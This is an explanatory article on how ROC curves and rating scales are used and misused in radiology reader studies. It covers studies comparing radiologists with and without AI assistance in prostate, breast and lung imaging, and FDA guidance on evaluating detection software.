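Expectations about how common disease is can affect how radiologists read the same images. Reed, Ryan and colleagues, in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, had 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest images twice, telling them to expect a different number of abnormal images each time. Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues (2016), in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, summarize earlier eye-tracking research on chest radiographs in which readers who expected more disease examined the images for longer but were no more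 accurate. *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), however, found that specificity fell when radiologists expected a high prevalence after receiving certain kinds of clinical context. A study's instructions can therefore shift readers' thresholds before they see a case.

Ratings can also change during a session. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* examined studies with added lesions and found that, in the three largest, the average score for abnormal cases fell over the session. Readers gave fewer of these cases 100%, more of them 0%, or both. An ROC curve built from the whole session combines early and late ratings as if readers had used the same thresholds throughout.

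A study can also influence its own results by training readers to use the whole scale. In a 1990 experiment included in the review, four radiologists rated 300 chest images before and after such training. The training had no significant effect for interstitial disease or pneumothorax, but it changed two readers' accuracy for lung nodules. Boone and colleagues report the conclusion that encouraging readers to use the full scale might introduce bias.

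### Comparing ratios instead of scores

A study can misjudge how accurate readers are and still show correctly that one imaging method is better than another. Samuelson and Abbey (2017) tested this for breast imaging in *The Reproducibility of Changes in Diagnostic Figures of Merit*, and their results are the strongest evidence that ROC measures from the laboratory also apply in clinical practice. They list 10 laboratory studies and 11 clinical ones, grouped by whether they compare digital with film mammography, mammography with and without ultrasound, or digital mammography with and without tomosynthesis. The laboratory studies had 98 to 625 patients, of whom 7% to 50% had cancer. The clinical studies had 2,637 to 454,850 patients, of whom about 0.5% to 1.5% had cancer.

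For each study, Samuelson and Abbey divided the result with the new method by the result with the old one. A relative AUC of 1.08, for example, means that the new method's AUC is 8% higher. They calculated the same kind of ratio for sensitivity, FPF and expected utility, which is

expected utility = TPF − β × FPF

Here β is the number of percentage points of sensitivity needed to justify one more percentage point of false positives. The formula uses the point on the ROC curve where the slope equals β. A more lenient threshold adds enough sensitivity to justify the extra false positives only to the left of that point. Abbey and colleagues had earlier estimated β at about 1.03 from mammography practice in the United States. In the terms of the net benefit formula, β is (1 − p)/(W × p), so if 0.5% of women have cancer, a β of 1.03 means accepting about 193 false positives to find one more cancer.

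For the reader in the five-level example, expected utility is 0.359 if only a 5 counts as positive, 0.536 with a cut at 4, 0.552 with a cut at 3 and 0.405 with a cut at 2, so the best cut is 3. Because β is close to 1, these values are almost the same as Youden's index.

Samuelson and Abbey then used an approximate χ² test to check whether the studies in each set could all be estimating the same ratio. The table gives the resulting probabilities. A low value means the studies differ by more than chance would easily explain.

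| Comparison | Relative sensitivity | Relative FPF | Relative AUC | Relative expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital or film mammography | 0.17 | < 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| With or without ultrasound | 0.003 | < 0.0001 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| With or without tomosynthesis | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Samuelson and Abbey conclude that ratios of AUC and expected utility are reproducible across laboratory and clinic, whereas those of sensitivity and FPF are not. The FPF result is expected if thresholds differ between settings. In the 2010 tomosynthesis experiment, for example, the FPF ratio was 0.18 for reader 6, who had many false positives to remove, and 1 for reader 2, who had few. Thresholds also change within clinical practice. One study in Boone and colleagues' review found that recall rates fell from 20.1% to 16.2% after radiologists began reading mammograms in uninterrupted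 batches, with no significant change in cancer detection.

The evidence for AUC is less uniform than the conclusion suggests. Samuelson and Abbey report no evidence of different relative AUCs in any of the three sets, but the p-value for digital and film mammography was 0.04, below the usual 0.05 threshold. This is weak evidence of a difference, because they did not correct for multiple tests, and three independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 12% of the time. In the same set, however, relative sensitivity was more consistent than relative AUC.

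A high probability in this test doesn't establish that the ratios are equal. Suppose a laboratory study finds a relative AUC of 1.07 and a clinical study finds 1.00, each with a standard error of 0.03. The test would give a probability of about 0.10, even though the new method helped in the laboratory but not in the clinic. The test can detect smaller differences in FPF, because clinical studies with hundreds of thousands of women measure it very precisely. Samuelson and Abbey acknowledge that they probably underestimated the uncertainty in some of the clinical FPF ratios, which would make those studies appear to disagree more than they do.

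### AUCs for clinics that reported none

All ten laboratory studies reported an AUC, but only three of the 11 clinical studies did. *Estimating screening mammography receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves* explains that a reliable curve requires a graded answer and a verified diagnosis for every patient, so researchers usually estimate such curves only in retrospective reader studies. None of the five clinical studies of tomosynthesis reported an AUC, so the closest agreement in the table, 0.87, relies entirely on clinical AUCs inferred from other results.

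When a clinic published only recalls and cancers found, estimating the AUC requires assuming a shape for the ROC curve. For four of the five clinical tomosynthesis studies, Samuelson and Abbey also had to assume how many of the women had cancer. The AUC depends on this number, but relative sensitivity doesn't, because the total number of cancers cancels out when one sensitivity is divided by the other.

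An invented example shows how much these assumptions could matter. Among 10,000 women, an old method finds 45 cancers with an FPF of 0.10, and a new one finds 60 with an FPF of 0.08. The rows of the table use the lowest and highest prevalence that Samuelson and Abbey assumed for the tomosynthesis studies. The last two columns compare results from a smooth curve, drawn through each point assuming equal spread in both groups, with results from the formula for binary responses.

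| Assumed cancers | Sensitivity, old method | Sensitivity, new method | Relative AUC, smooth curve | Relative AUC, binary formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| 95 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 1.11 | 1.13 |

With the smooth curve, a wrong guess about prevalence changes the ratio by only 0.02, which is a good reason to compare ratios. The choice of curve changes the ratio more, especially in the first row. The clinical AUCs in this set therefore summarize yes-or-no decisions under a statistical model, and their agreement with the laboratory results doesn't show that clinicians' ratings in practice would give the same result.

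Expected utility is easier to calculate from clinical decisions, because an analyst who assumes that radiologists already work near the best point on their ROC curve can put a clinic's sensitivity and false-positive fraction (FPF) straight into the formula. The reproducibility of expected utility therefore mainly supports weighing sensitivity and false positives together, which a study can do without a confidence scale. Ratings are more useful in the laboratory, where readers may choose a threshold far from the one they use in practice. An analyst can use the curve from those ratings to estimate how the readers would perform closer to their clinical threshold.

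Even if the ratio is reproducible, patients may not benefit. If a new method raises the AUC by 8% in both settings, one screening program might use the improvement to find more cancers and another to recall fewer healthy women. In a third, radiologists might distinguish the cases better but make the same decisions. The AUC also counts every detected cancer equally, whether or not finding it early changes the outcome.

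All 21 studies compare imaging methods, and none tests an AI system. Their results are averages over groups of five to about 800 readers. The studies support using the AUC to compare two methods across a group, but they don't test whether one radiologist's laboratory curve describes that radiologist's decisions at work.

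## Rating scales that clinicians already use

Radiologists routinely report some examinations in numbered categories, and the category largely determines what happens to the patient next. An ROC curve built from these categories is easier to defend than one built from a 100-point confidence score, because radiologists already know the scale and many of its cut-offs correspond to clinical decisions.

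Three widely used scales are PI-RADS for MRI of the prostate, BI-RADS for breast imaging and Lung-RADS for lung cancer screening with CT. The table gives a simplified version of each. The breast column draws on the Hong Kong Health Bureau's *Management of Mammography Results*, and the lung column covers only solid nodules on a first scan. "Significant" prostate cancer means Gleason grade group 2 or higher, which excludes the least aggressive tumors.

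| Category | PI-RADS | BI-RADS | Lung-RADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Incomplete: more images or earlier ones needed | Incomplete: more images or earlier ones needed |
| 1 | Significant cancer very unlikely: often no biopsy | Nothing found: routine screening | No nodule, or a clearly benign one: scan in 12 months |
| 2 | Significant cancer unlikely: often no biopsy | Benign finding: routine screening | Under 6 mm: scan in 12 months |
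| 3 | Intermediate risk: biopsy for some or all men | Probably benign, risk up to 2%: follow-up in 6 months | 6 to under 8 mm: scan in 6 months |
| 4 | High risk: biopsy | Suspicious, risk 2–95%: consider biopsy | 4A, 8 to under 15 mm: scan in 3 months; 4B, 15 mm or more: further tests |
| 5 | Very high risk: biopsy | Risk of 95% or more: biopsy | Not used |

### Cut-offs as biopsy policies

After a prostate MRI, a hospital can offer a biopsy to every man in category 3 or above, or only to those in categories 4 and 5. An intermediate policy adds only the men in category 3 whose PSA density is at least 0.15, meaning their blood level of prostate-specific antigen is high for the size of their prostate.

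*Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging for Diagnosing Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2024) examined all three policies with 62 readers from 20 countries. The 400 cases included 133 men with significant cancer, and each reader interpreted about a quarter of the cases. They read each case first without and then with the images taken after an injection of contrast agent. The contrast images raised the average AUC only from 0.853 to 0.859, but their effect on decisions depended on the policy.

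| Men offered a biopsy | Change in sensitivity with contrast, percentage points | Change in specificity with contrast, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Categories 3–5 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Categories 4–5, and 3 with high PSA density | +1.6 | −2.9 |
| Categories 4–5 only | +3.8 | −3.5 |

The best choice depends on how many biopsies a doctor would accept to find one significant cancer. Twilt and colleagues found that using contrast with a cut-off at category 3 had the highest net benefit for doctors who would accept 10 to 20. The PSA-density policy was best with contrast for those who would accept between about 5 and 10, and best without contrast for those who would accept only 3 or 4. A hospital could adopt any of these combinations, but it probably wouldn't adopt a policy of biopsying every man whose suspicion score exceeds 37.

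Even clinical scales have some cut-offs that don't correspond to current decisions. PI-RADS categories 4 and 5 both lead to a biopsy, so an operating point that counts only category 5 as positive is hypothetical. BI-RADS divides category 4 into 4A, 4B and 4C at cancer risks of about 10% and 50%, but all three usually lead to a biopsy. The boundary between 4A and 4B would affect care only if a clinic changed its policy, for example by monitoring 4A lesions. Minichetti (2026), in *BI-RADS v2025*, reports that the new edition of BI-RADS preserves the general link between category and care.

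### The order of the BI-RADS categories

BI-RADS works less well as a rating scale at screening, where most reports use only categories 1, 2 and 0. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Confused about BI-RADS 0*, radiologists should use category 0 only when a screening mammogram needs further images or a comparison with earlier ones. Category 0 has the lowest number but indicates more concern than 1, 2 or 3. For an examination with several findings, Radiopaedia's *Breast imaging reporting and data system (BI-RADS)* ranks the categories, from lowest to highest, as 1, 2, 3, 6, 0, 4, 5. Category 6 is a cancer that a biopsy has already confirmed.

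Categories 1 and 2 remain a problem even after the numbers are reordered, because both mean that the radiologist sees no evidence of cancer. Women in either category return to routine screening. A radiologist who describes a harmless cyst isn't necessarily more worried than one who sees nothing.

In *BI-RADS Data Should Not Be Used to Estimate ROC Curves*, Jiang and Metz (2010) welcomed the use of ROC analysis in large clinical studies but argued against estimating ROC curves from BI-RADS data in screening mammography. They made hypothetical changes to the results of a then-recent study and concluded that the BI-RADS categories are not a reliable basis for the curves.

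*Estimating Screening-Mammography Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves from Stratified Random Samples* reproduces results from the Digital Mammography Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST) that allow a similar check.

| BI-RADS category | Women without cancer | Women with cancer | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,232 | 51 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 8,538 | 26 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 3,546 | 177 | 47.5 |

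The next table shows the area that these counts give under different orders. The last column uses a normal-distribution curve through the observed points. When categories 1 and 2 tie, there is only one point, so the curve also requires assuming equal spread.

| Order, from least to most suspicious | Empirical AUC | AUC from a fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2, then 0 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 2, then 1, then 0 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
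| 1 and 2 tied, then 0 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The fitted area varies by 0.09 across the three rows, although every woman's care is the same in all of them. An analyst who ranked the ratings in numerical order, with 0 lowest, would get an empirical area of 0.21, far worse than guessing.

The counts also give some support for ranking category 2 above category 1, because cancer was nearly twice as common in category 2. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps radiologists sometimes mistook a cancer for a benign finding. But this ranking is unreliable for an individual reader. Two radiologists who recall exactly the same women will have different curves if one mentions every harmless cyst and the other leaves them out.

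Despite Jiang and Metz's objection, BI-RADS can still give the right area under the ROC curve (AUC). In their experiment with Nishikawa, the average AUC was similar with BI-RADS and with a nine-point scale, though less precise with BI-RADS. They encouraged new clinical trial designs in which radiologists could record their confidence on a properly ordered scale without introducing bias. DMIST had already collected a separate seven-point score for the likelihood of malignancy, and the researchers who reproduced its counts used that score for their ROC curves instead of BI-RADS.

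The objection is also weaker after a recalled woman has had further imaging, because radiologists can then use categories 3, 4A, 4B, 4C and 5, which run in order of estimated risk. Combining categories 1 and 2 at the bottom gives six ordered levels for deciding whether a finding is malignant.

### Lung-RADS and nodules that nobody found

A nodule's Lung-RADS category depends mainly on its size and type, and on whether it is new or growing. On a first scan, a solid nodule of 7.9 mm is in category 3 and one of 8.0 mm is in category 4A. A hazy "ground-glass" nodule just under 30 mm is in category 2. These cut-offs determine when a patient returns, so a lung cancer curve based on them describes real choices about follow-up.

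However, most of the ranking comes from the rules rather than the radiologist's own suspicion. Two radiologists who measure the same nodule the same way will usually assign the same category, even if one is much better at recognizing cancer. The main exception is category 4X, which a radiologist can use when other features of a nodule make it more suspicious.

Lung-RADS doesn't record how confident a radiologist is that a nodule is present. Mallett and colleagues reject some researchers' suggestion of using lesion size as a confidence score for detection, because an absent lesion can't be measured. Suppose a radiologist can't decide whether a 9 mm shadow is a solid nodule or a blood vessel. The patient goes in category 4A if the radiologist calls it a nodule and category 1 if the radiologist calls it a vessel, and no category in between expresses the doubt. A radiologist who overlooks the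 shadow also chooses category 1. Lung-RADS therefore has many categories but provides essentially one operating point for detecting nodules.

### How many levels are enough

A common rule is that drawing an ROC curve for an individual reader requires a rating scale with at least five levels. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020) state this rule in *Docs are ROCs* when discussing how to average clinicians' performance, citing a 2018 review of ROC methods by Obuchowski and Bullen. They consider it reasonable to draw a curve for each reader and then average the curves when the scale has five or more levels, but they rule out this approach for yes-or-no diagnoses.

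A five-level scale gives four points on an ROC curve, which are often enough to show its shape. Hadjiiski and colleagues found almost the same area under the curve with 5 levels as with 100. But getting all four points depends on readers using every level, for both diseased and healthy patients. The seven-point scores from DMIST are an example of readers not using every level in this way.

| Scores counted as positive | FPF | TPF |
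|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.00002 | 0.03 |
| 6–7 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
| 5–7 | 0.001 | 0.16 |
| 4–7 | 0.024 | 0.41 |
| 3–7 | 0.076 | 0.56 |
| 2–7 | 0.231 | 0.63 |

Only 56 of the 42,236 women without cancer scored 5, 6 or 7, so the first three points lie almost on the left edge of the graph. The rightmost 77% of the horizontal axis has no observations, because that share of the women without cancer scored 1. So did 122 of the 334 women with cancer. The empirical area is 0.753. The scale easily meets the five-level rule, but the extra levels added little to the area. Combining the top four levels into one lowers it only to 0.751, and a single cut between 2 and 3 still gives 0.742.

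Researchers could spread the scores more evenly by choosing more healthy cases that look suspicious, but this changes what they measure. The researchers who reproduced the DMIST counts simulated this kind of selection. In the trial, about 91% of the women without cancer were in BI-RADS 1 or 2. Reducing that share to 50% in the simulated studies lowered the AUC by 0.07 to 0.14 on average, depending on how closely the malignancy scores followed the BI-RADS categories. Statistically filling in the missing easy cases brought the average error below 0.003.

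Researchers should therefore report how many diseased and healthy cases each reader placed at each level, as well as the number of levels on the scale. The rule is also purely statistical, so a 100-point scale for lung nodules satisfies it, even though Oakden-Rayner and Palmer criticize that use because it doesn't match clinical practice.

### Prostate AI and radiologists in PI-CAI

The 62 readers in the contrast study were also taking part in PI-CAI, an international comparison of AI with radiologists. In *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024) describe the AI system, which they developed on 9,207 examinations and tested on 1,000 others, including the 400 that the radiologists read. On those 400, the AI system had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologists 0.86. Saha and colleagues conclude that the system could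 support doctors in primary diagnosis.

The readers scored lesions with PI-RADS, but their ROC curves came from a separate 0–100 suspicion score for each man. Counting PI-RADS categories 3 to 5 as positive set the operating point, where the readers' average sensitivity was 89.4% and their specificity 57.7%. According to *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*, the AI system found 6.8% more significant cancers at the same specificity and gave markedly fewer false positives at the same sensitivity. These comparisons are stronger evidence than the difference in AUC because they don't depend on how the radiologists used the 0–100 scale.

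Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, then tested AI as an aid. Sixty-one readers interpreted scans from a different set of 360 men, 122 of whom had significant cancer. Each read 60 cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart, and again gave PI-RADS categories and a score from 0 to 100. Grand Challenge's *PI-CAI*, in its instructions for a related workshop, describes this score as a likelihood of cancer and "not a confidence score". The difference matters because a reader can be very confident that a man's risk is about 50%.

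| PI-RADS category | Readings without AI | Share with significant cancer | Readings with AI | Share with significant cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1,203 | 6% | 1,255 | 3% |
| 3 | 744 | 15% | 724 | 14% |
| 4 | 821 | 45% | 792 | 47% |
| 5 | 892 | 77% | 889 | 81% |

The readers didn't record categories 1 and 2 separately, so PI-RADS had only four levels here, too few for the five-level rule. But the readings are well spread across them, and the share with cancer rises at each step. The next table compares three ways of calculating the area from these readers' answers. The PI-RADS row is approximate because it pools all the readers and uses the rounded percentages above.

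| Answers used | AUC without AI | AUC with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, with a cut at PI-RADS 3 | 0.705 | 0.735 | 0.03 |
| PI-RADS, four levels | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.03 |

The benefit of AI assistance is about the same on every scale, but the AI's lead over unassisted readers depends on the scale. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.947, which was 0.065 higher than the unassisted readers' AUC with the 0–100 scores and about 0.10 higher with PI-RADS. The gap may be larger with PI-RADS partly because pooling readers who use it differently tends to lower the combined curve.

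The extra grades in PI-RADS are also more useful than those in the earlier examples. Using four levels instead of yes or no raises the area by about 0.14, all of it from ranking men whom the readers had called positive. In the five-level example, most of the gain came from cases called negative. The PI-RADS grades can affect care because hospitals differ on whether every man in category 3 needs a biopsy.

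Even with the scale, the individual curves are imprecise. With 60 cases per reader, about 20 of them with cancer, the tutorial review's rule of thumb gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09 on either side of an AUC of 0.88. Most differences between two readers would be smaller than that margin.

### The same scale in the clinic

Readers in a study may use familiar categories differently than they do at work. In the original clinical reports, radiologists put 8% of the 360 men in PI-RADS 3 and 48% in categories 1 or 2. In the unassisted study readings, those shares were 20% and 33%. Twilt and colleagues suggest that less experienced readers, variable image quality and an unfamiliar reading environment may explain the many 3s. The readers may also have worried more about missing a cancer than about causing an unnecessary biopsy.

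The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* reports that the PI-CAI system outperformed the study's readers but was not shown to be non-inferior to readings from routine practice, where radiologists had the patient's history and could consult colleagues. However, the reference standard may have favored the routine readings because they helped decide which men had a biopsy and where the needle went.

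The same problem affects curves built directly from clinical categories. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, a 2025 study of 252 patients at six sites, the radiologists' routine five-category scores gave an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.91 for the AI software. Researchers assumed that men with a negative MRI and no biopsy were free of significant cancer. If a radiologist had missed a cancer in one of these men, the miss would have counted as a correct negative, and a correct detection by the software would have counted as a false positive.

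*Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, from 2026, avoids that assumption because all the men had biopsies. It compares radiologists and AI software on the same PI-RADS scale. The radiologists' AUC was 0.763 and the software's was 0.739, a difference that could be due to chance, but their decisions differed. With a cutoff at category 3, radiologists had a sensitivity of 96.0% and a specificity of 20.9%, compared with 91.3% and 37.2% for the software. Among the 830 men with significant cancer and 129 without, the software would have missed about 39 more cancers and given about 21 fewer false positives. Such a high proportion of cancers is unusual, even among men referred for a prostate MRI, so the balance would be different in a clinic where most men don't have significant cancer.

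## What published reader studies do and what the FDA recommends

The prostate studies are easy to check because they report how many readings fell at each level of the scale and how many of those patients had cancer. Few articles give this information. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 51 reader studies published between 2010 and early 2013. The reviewers included Halligan, Altman and Mallett, who had met problems with confidence scores in CT colonography and wanted to know whether other researchers had met them too.

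Readers had to detect lesions in 28 of the studies, characterise them in 11, and do both in 12. Twenty-five studies used a scale of up to ten categories, and another 25 used a longer or continuous one. The table shows how many studies reported the details needed to judge the AUC.

| Detail reported | Studies, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Type of rating scale | 50 |
| Training of readers on the scale | 6 |
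| Distribution of the ratings | 3 |
| Method of drawing or fitting the curve | 20 |
| Any ROC curve | 30 |
| Curves for individual readers | 6 |
| Observed points behind the curve | 4 |
| Change in sensitivity or specificity | 24 |

Seventeen studies stated that their data met the assumptions of the statistical model, but only three described the ratings, and in all three the ratings were not normally distributed. Of the four studies that showed observed points, two had none in the right-hand quarter of the graph. In the other studies with curves, readers could not tell how much of the curve was extrapolation.

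These omissions matter because the effects under study were small, with an average change in AUC of 0.051. In one of the studies that Bullen and colleagues reanalyzed, just switching between a fitted and an empirical curve changed the median area by 0.033. Some of that error cancels when researchers use the same method for both conditions, but in the colonography study it didn't, and some readers' areas moved in the wrong direction.

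Studies rarely showed curves for individual readers, and such curves would have been imprecise. The median study had 48 patients with disease and 38 without. By the tutorial review's rule of thumb, about 40 cases of each kind give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 on either side of an AUC of 0.85, so a change of 0.05 in one reader's AUC could easily go undetected in such a study.

Dendumrongsup and colleagues also checked whether studies distinguished lesions that readers dismissed from lesions they never noticed, as the search model does. This distinction could have arisen in 22 of the studies, but none mentioned it. The lowest rating in those studies may therefore cover both kinds of lesion.

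The reviewers favor training readers on the scale so that they all understand how it relates to the task. They add that readers must be encouraged to use the full range if their ratings are to be normally distributed. Halligan, Altman and Mallett argued the following year that training readers to spread their scores conflicts with clinical practice. Their objection applies to only part of what the reviewers say. Explaining whether a 60 refers to the chance of cancer or to the visibility of a lesion makes the answers more comparable without requiring readers to express doubts they don't have.

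The review probably makes the field look more careful than it is. It found studies through their citations of key papers on ROC methods, and researchers who cite such papers are likely to take more care than average.

### Answer formats in studies of AI for cancer

A more recent review by Zhao, Packer and colleagues, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, covers 34 studies in which radiologists diagnosed cancer with and without AI. The search included work from 2014 to February 2024. The review doesn't count how many studies used each answer format, but it describes each study's diagnostic task in a phrase or two. The next table sorts the studies by those descriptions.

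| Answer that readers gave | Studies |
|---|---|
| Three or four levels | 5 |
| PI-RADS, five levels | 2 |
| 100-point or continuous scale | 4 |
| Level of confidence, scale not described | 1 |
| One of two answers | 5 |
| Another format, or not described | 17 |

At least 12 of the 34 studies used graded answers, but five of those 12 had too few levels to meet the five-level rule that Oakden-Rayner and Palmer cite. The 17 studies in the last row may well have used graded answers too, since a short task description can omit that detail.

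The studies matched answer formats to tasks in nearly the opposite way from that advised by Gur and colleagues, whose doubts about ratings concern detection. About two-thirds of the studies with graded answers asked readers to find something. In one of them, from 2023, Chao and colleagues had four junior radiologists look for lung nodules on 200 CT scans and rate their suspicion on a 100-point scale. All five studies with a two-way answer concerned disease that readers could already see. They asked whether an ovarian or salivary gland tumor was malignant, whether a nasal tumor had invaded the eye socket, and whether a diseased colon had cancer or diverticulitis.

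Some researchers collected both a rating and a decision. In a 2020 study by Jang and colleagues, nine readers looked for lung cancer on chest radiographs. They gave a score on a 100-point scale and said whether they would recommend a follow-up CT scan. The CT recommendation gives each reader a real operating point, because doctors make this decision after reading a chest radiograph. Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 12 readers to rate a nodule's risk of malignancy out of 100 and recommend how to manage it.

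Zhao and colleagues found an AUC in 16 of the 34 studies and could reconstruct counts of correct and incorrect calls for 23. Of those 23, only the study by Kim and colleagues stated the threshold behind its sensitivity and specificity. Omitting the threshold is a serious problem when readers gave ratings, because sensitivity and specificity depend on it. For the reader in the five-level example, sensitivity is 0.82 with a threshold of 3 and 0.66 with a threshold of 4.

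Across the 23 studies, AI assistance raised pooled sensitivity from 0.67 to 0.79 and specificity from 0.82 to 0.87. A change of threshold alone can't raise both. The evidence is still weak, since the confidence intervals with and without AI overlap and the studies differ widely in cancers, scans and readers. Comparing each reader's results with and without AI would be more precise, but only two of the studies reported the confidence intervals needed to do this.

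### Counting nodules instead of rating patients

Reviews of lung nodule detection often omit the ROC curve. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance in CT-Based Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) combined seven studies published between 2010 and 2022. All seven reported sensitivity, and five reported false positives per scan. The review gives no AUC for any of them and doesn't record whether readers gave ratings. The AUCs are missing partly because the reviewers searched for sensitivity and false positives and excluded studies without usable data on either.

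These measures suit the task in one respect, because a patient may have several nodules. A radiologist who marks only one of five nodules has not read the scan correctly, even though a yes-or-no answer for the whole patient would be right. But specificity for individual nodules is hard to define, because a healthy lung has no fixed number of places where a nodule could have been, so researchers count false marks per scan instead.

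The five studies with both measures were led by Bogoni, Foti, Kozuka, Roos and Murchison, and the table gives their results. The studies counted false positives differently, so the last two columns can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Study | Sensitivity, unaided | Sensitivity, with AI | False positives per scan, unaided | False positives per scan, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
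| Bogoni (2012) | 44% | 57% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Foti (2010) | 74% | 86% | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Kozuka (2020) | 21% | 38% | 1.11 | 2.97 |
| Roos (2010) | 53% | 69% | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| Murchison (2022) | 72% | 80% | 0.11 | 0.16 |

In Foti's study, readers found more nodules and made slightly fewer false marks with the software, so they clearly did better with it. In the other four studies, they found more but also made more false marks. They might have gotten the same result without AI by marking more doubtful spots.

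The number of additional false marks per additional nodule varied a great deal. Kozuka's two readers together found about 250 more nodules with AI and made about 220 more false marks, or roughly 0.9 per additional nodule. Bogoni's five readers found about 87 more nodules and made about 17 more false marks, or 0.2 per additional nodule. A clinic could use these counts, much as it could use net benefit, to decide whether the additional nodules were worth the false marks, but it couldn't tell from them how much of the gain came from better detection.

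A confidence rating for each mark would help here, and it would avoid most of the trouble with grading scans that look normal, because readers would rate only the places they had marked. Suppose Kozuka's readers had given such ratings. An analyst could then discard the least confident marks from the readings with AI until false positives fell from 2.97 to 1.11 per scan, the unaided level. If the remaining marks still identified more than 21% of the nodules, a more lenient threshold alone wouldn't explain the gain. This comparison assumes that marks with lower ratings are more likely to be wrong.

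*Examining the effectiveness of a deep learning-based computer-aided breast cancer detection system*, a study of breast ultrasound, used a related method called JAFROC, which compares the ratings of marked lesions with the rating of the highest-rated false mark on each normal case. The researchers also reported sensitivity and specificity for each breast. The software alone had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 2.2%, so it flagged nearly every healthy breast. Such an aid can still be useful if readers easily dismiss its false alarms, and the readers' decisions are the best evidence of whether they do.

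### A rating scale that defined the disease

Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2024) used a confidence scale both to decide which patients counted as diseased and to measure how well the tested readers did. In their emergency radiograph study from Munich, *Nonradiology Health Care Professionals Significantly Benefit From AI Assistance*, nine doctors read 563 chest radiographs without AI and again with it about 12 months later. Three were board-certified radiologists, three were radiology residents, and three were residents from other specialties who had worked in the emergency unit. They scored each of four findings, including pneumothorax, from 0 (no suspicion) to 4 (certain presence).

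No independent test such as CT settled each case, so the reference standard came from the scores of three board-certified radiologists. Their scores were converted to yes-or-no answers at each of the four possible cutoffs. The strictest cutoff counted only a score of 4 as disease, and the most lenient counted any score of 1 or higher. At each cutoff, a finding counted as present if at least two of the three radiologists scored it that high. Under the most lenient cutoff, a patient could therefore count as having a pneumothorax because two radiologists had thought it "unlikely" but not impossible.

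Rudolph and colleagues emphasize the results from this lenient version. To compare groups of residents, they added each group's three scores for each image. They count 15 possible levels, but three scores from 0 to 4 can give only 13 different totals. For the residents from other specialties, the AUC for pneumothorax rose from 0.846 to 0.974 with AI. At a fixed specificity of 0.953, sensitivity rose from 0.714 to 0.928. The reported accuracies imply that about 60 patients counted as having a pneumothorax, so about 13 more of them were detected with AI.

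The researchers calculated those sensitivities from the combined scores, not from decisions that residents made. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores without AI, chose the point with the highest Youden's index, and found the sensitivity with AI at the same specificity. This has the advantage of removing a shift in threshold from the comparison. But a resident alone in an emergency unit can't combine three people's scores, and wouldn't necessarily order treatment at the threshold with the highest index.

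The reference standard also favors AI assistance. Rudolph and colleagues used the board-certified radiologists' scores from the reading with AI as the standard, because they considered that reading the most accurate. If the software led both the specialists and the residents to call a harmless shadow abnormal, the residents' answer would count as correct. This probably doesn't explain all of the less experienced residents' large improvement, but the true size of that improvement is uncertain.

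Curve fitting failed with the strictest reference standard for pneumothorax because the combined ratings gave too few data points. Gur and colleagues would expect this for a sharply defined finding. When the specialists were certain that a pneumothorax was there, the residents may have either been nearly certain too or missed it entirely, in which case even 13 levels would give few usable points.

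### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives companies that want to sell detection software in the United States a reason to collect ratings. It advises them on how to test whether the software helps clinicians. The FDA first issued this guidance in July 2012, and the version of September 28, 2022 replaced one from January 2020.

The guidance applies to computer-assisted detection devices, which mark or highlight parts of an image that may show an abnormality, such as polyps on CT colonography or clusters of calcium deposits on mammograms. It does not cover software for diagnosis, such as a program that estimates whether a known lesion is malignant, or software that triages urgent cases.

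The FDA's guidance is also not binding. The agency explains that "should" means that something is suggested or recommended, and companies may take another approach that satisfies the law. A binding regulation does apply to some of the software, including programs that look for breast cancer on mammograms and lung nodules on radiographs. Manufacturers must show that the device improves readers' performance, using "appropriate diagnostic accuracy measures." The guidance's summary of the regulation mentions neither the AUC nor a rating scale.

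The FDA recommends that the primary analysis include a summary measure from an ROC curve or from a variant that accounts for location. It recommends sensitivity and specificity as secondary endpoints. The agency accepts that other measures may be appropriate and asks companies to contact it if they are considering one.

The FDA also recommends that sensitivity and specificity come from an explicit clinical decision by the reader, such as recall or no recall, and "not indirectly from ratings data." In its example, readers first give a yes-or-no answer with a clinical justification and then immediately give a rating consistent with that answer. The VIPER mammography studies followed this order, and the guidance lists the article about them among its references. This procedure rules out reversals and records each reader's operating point. In the Munich study, an analyst would have to guess the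 operating points from the residents' scores.

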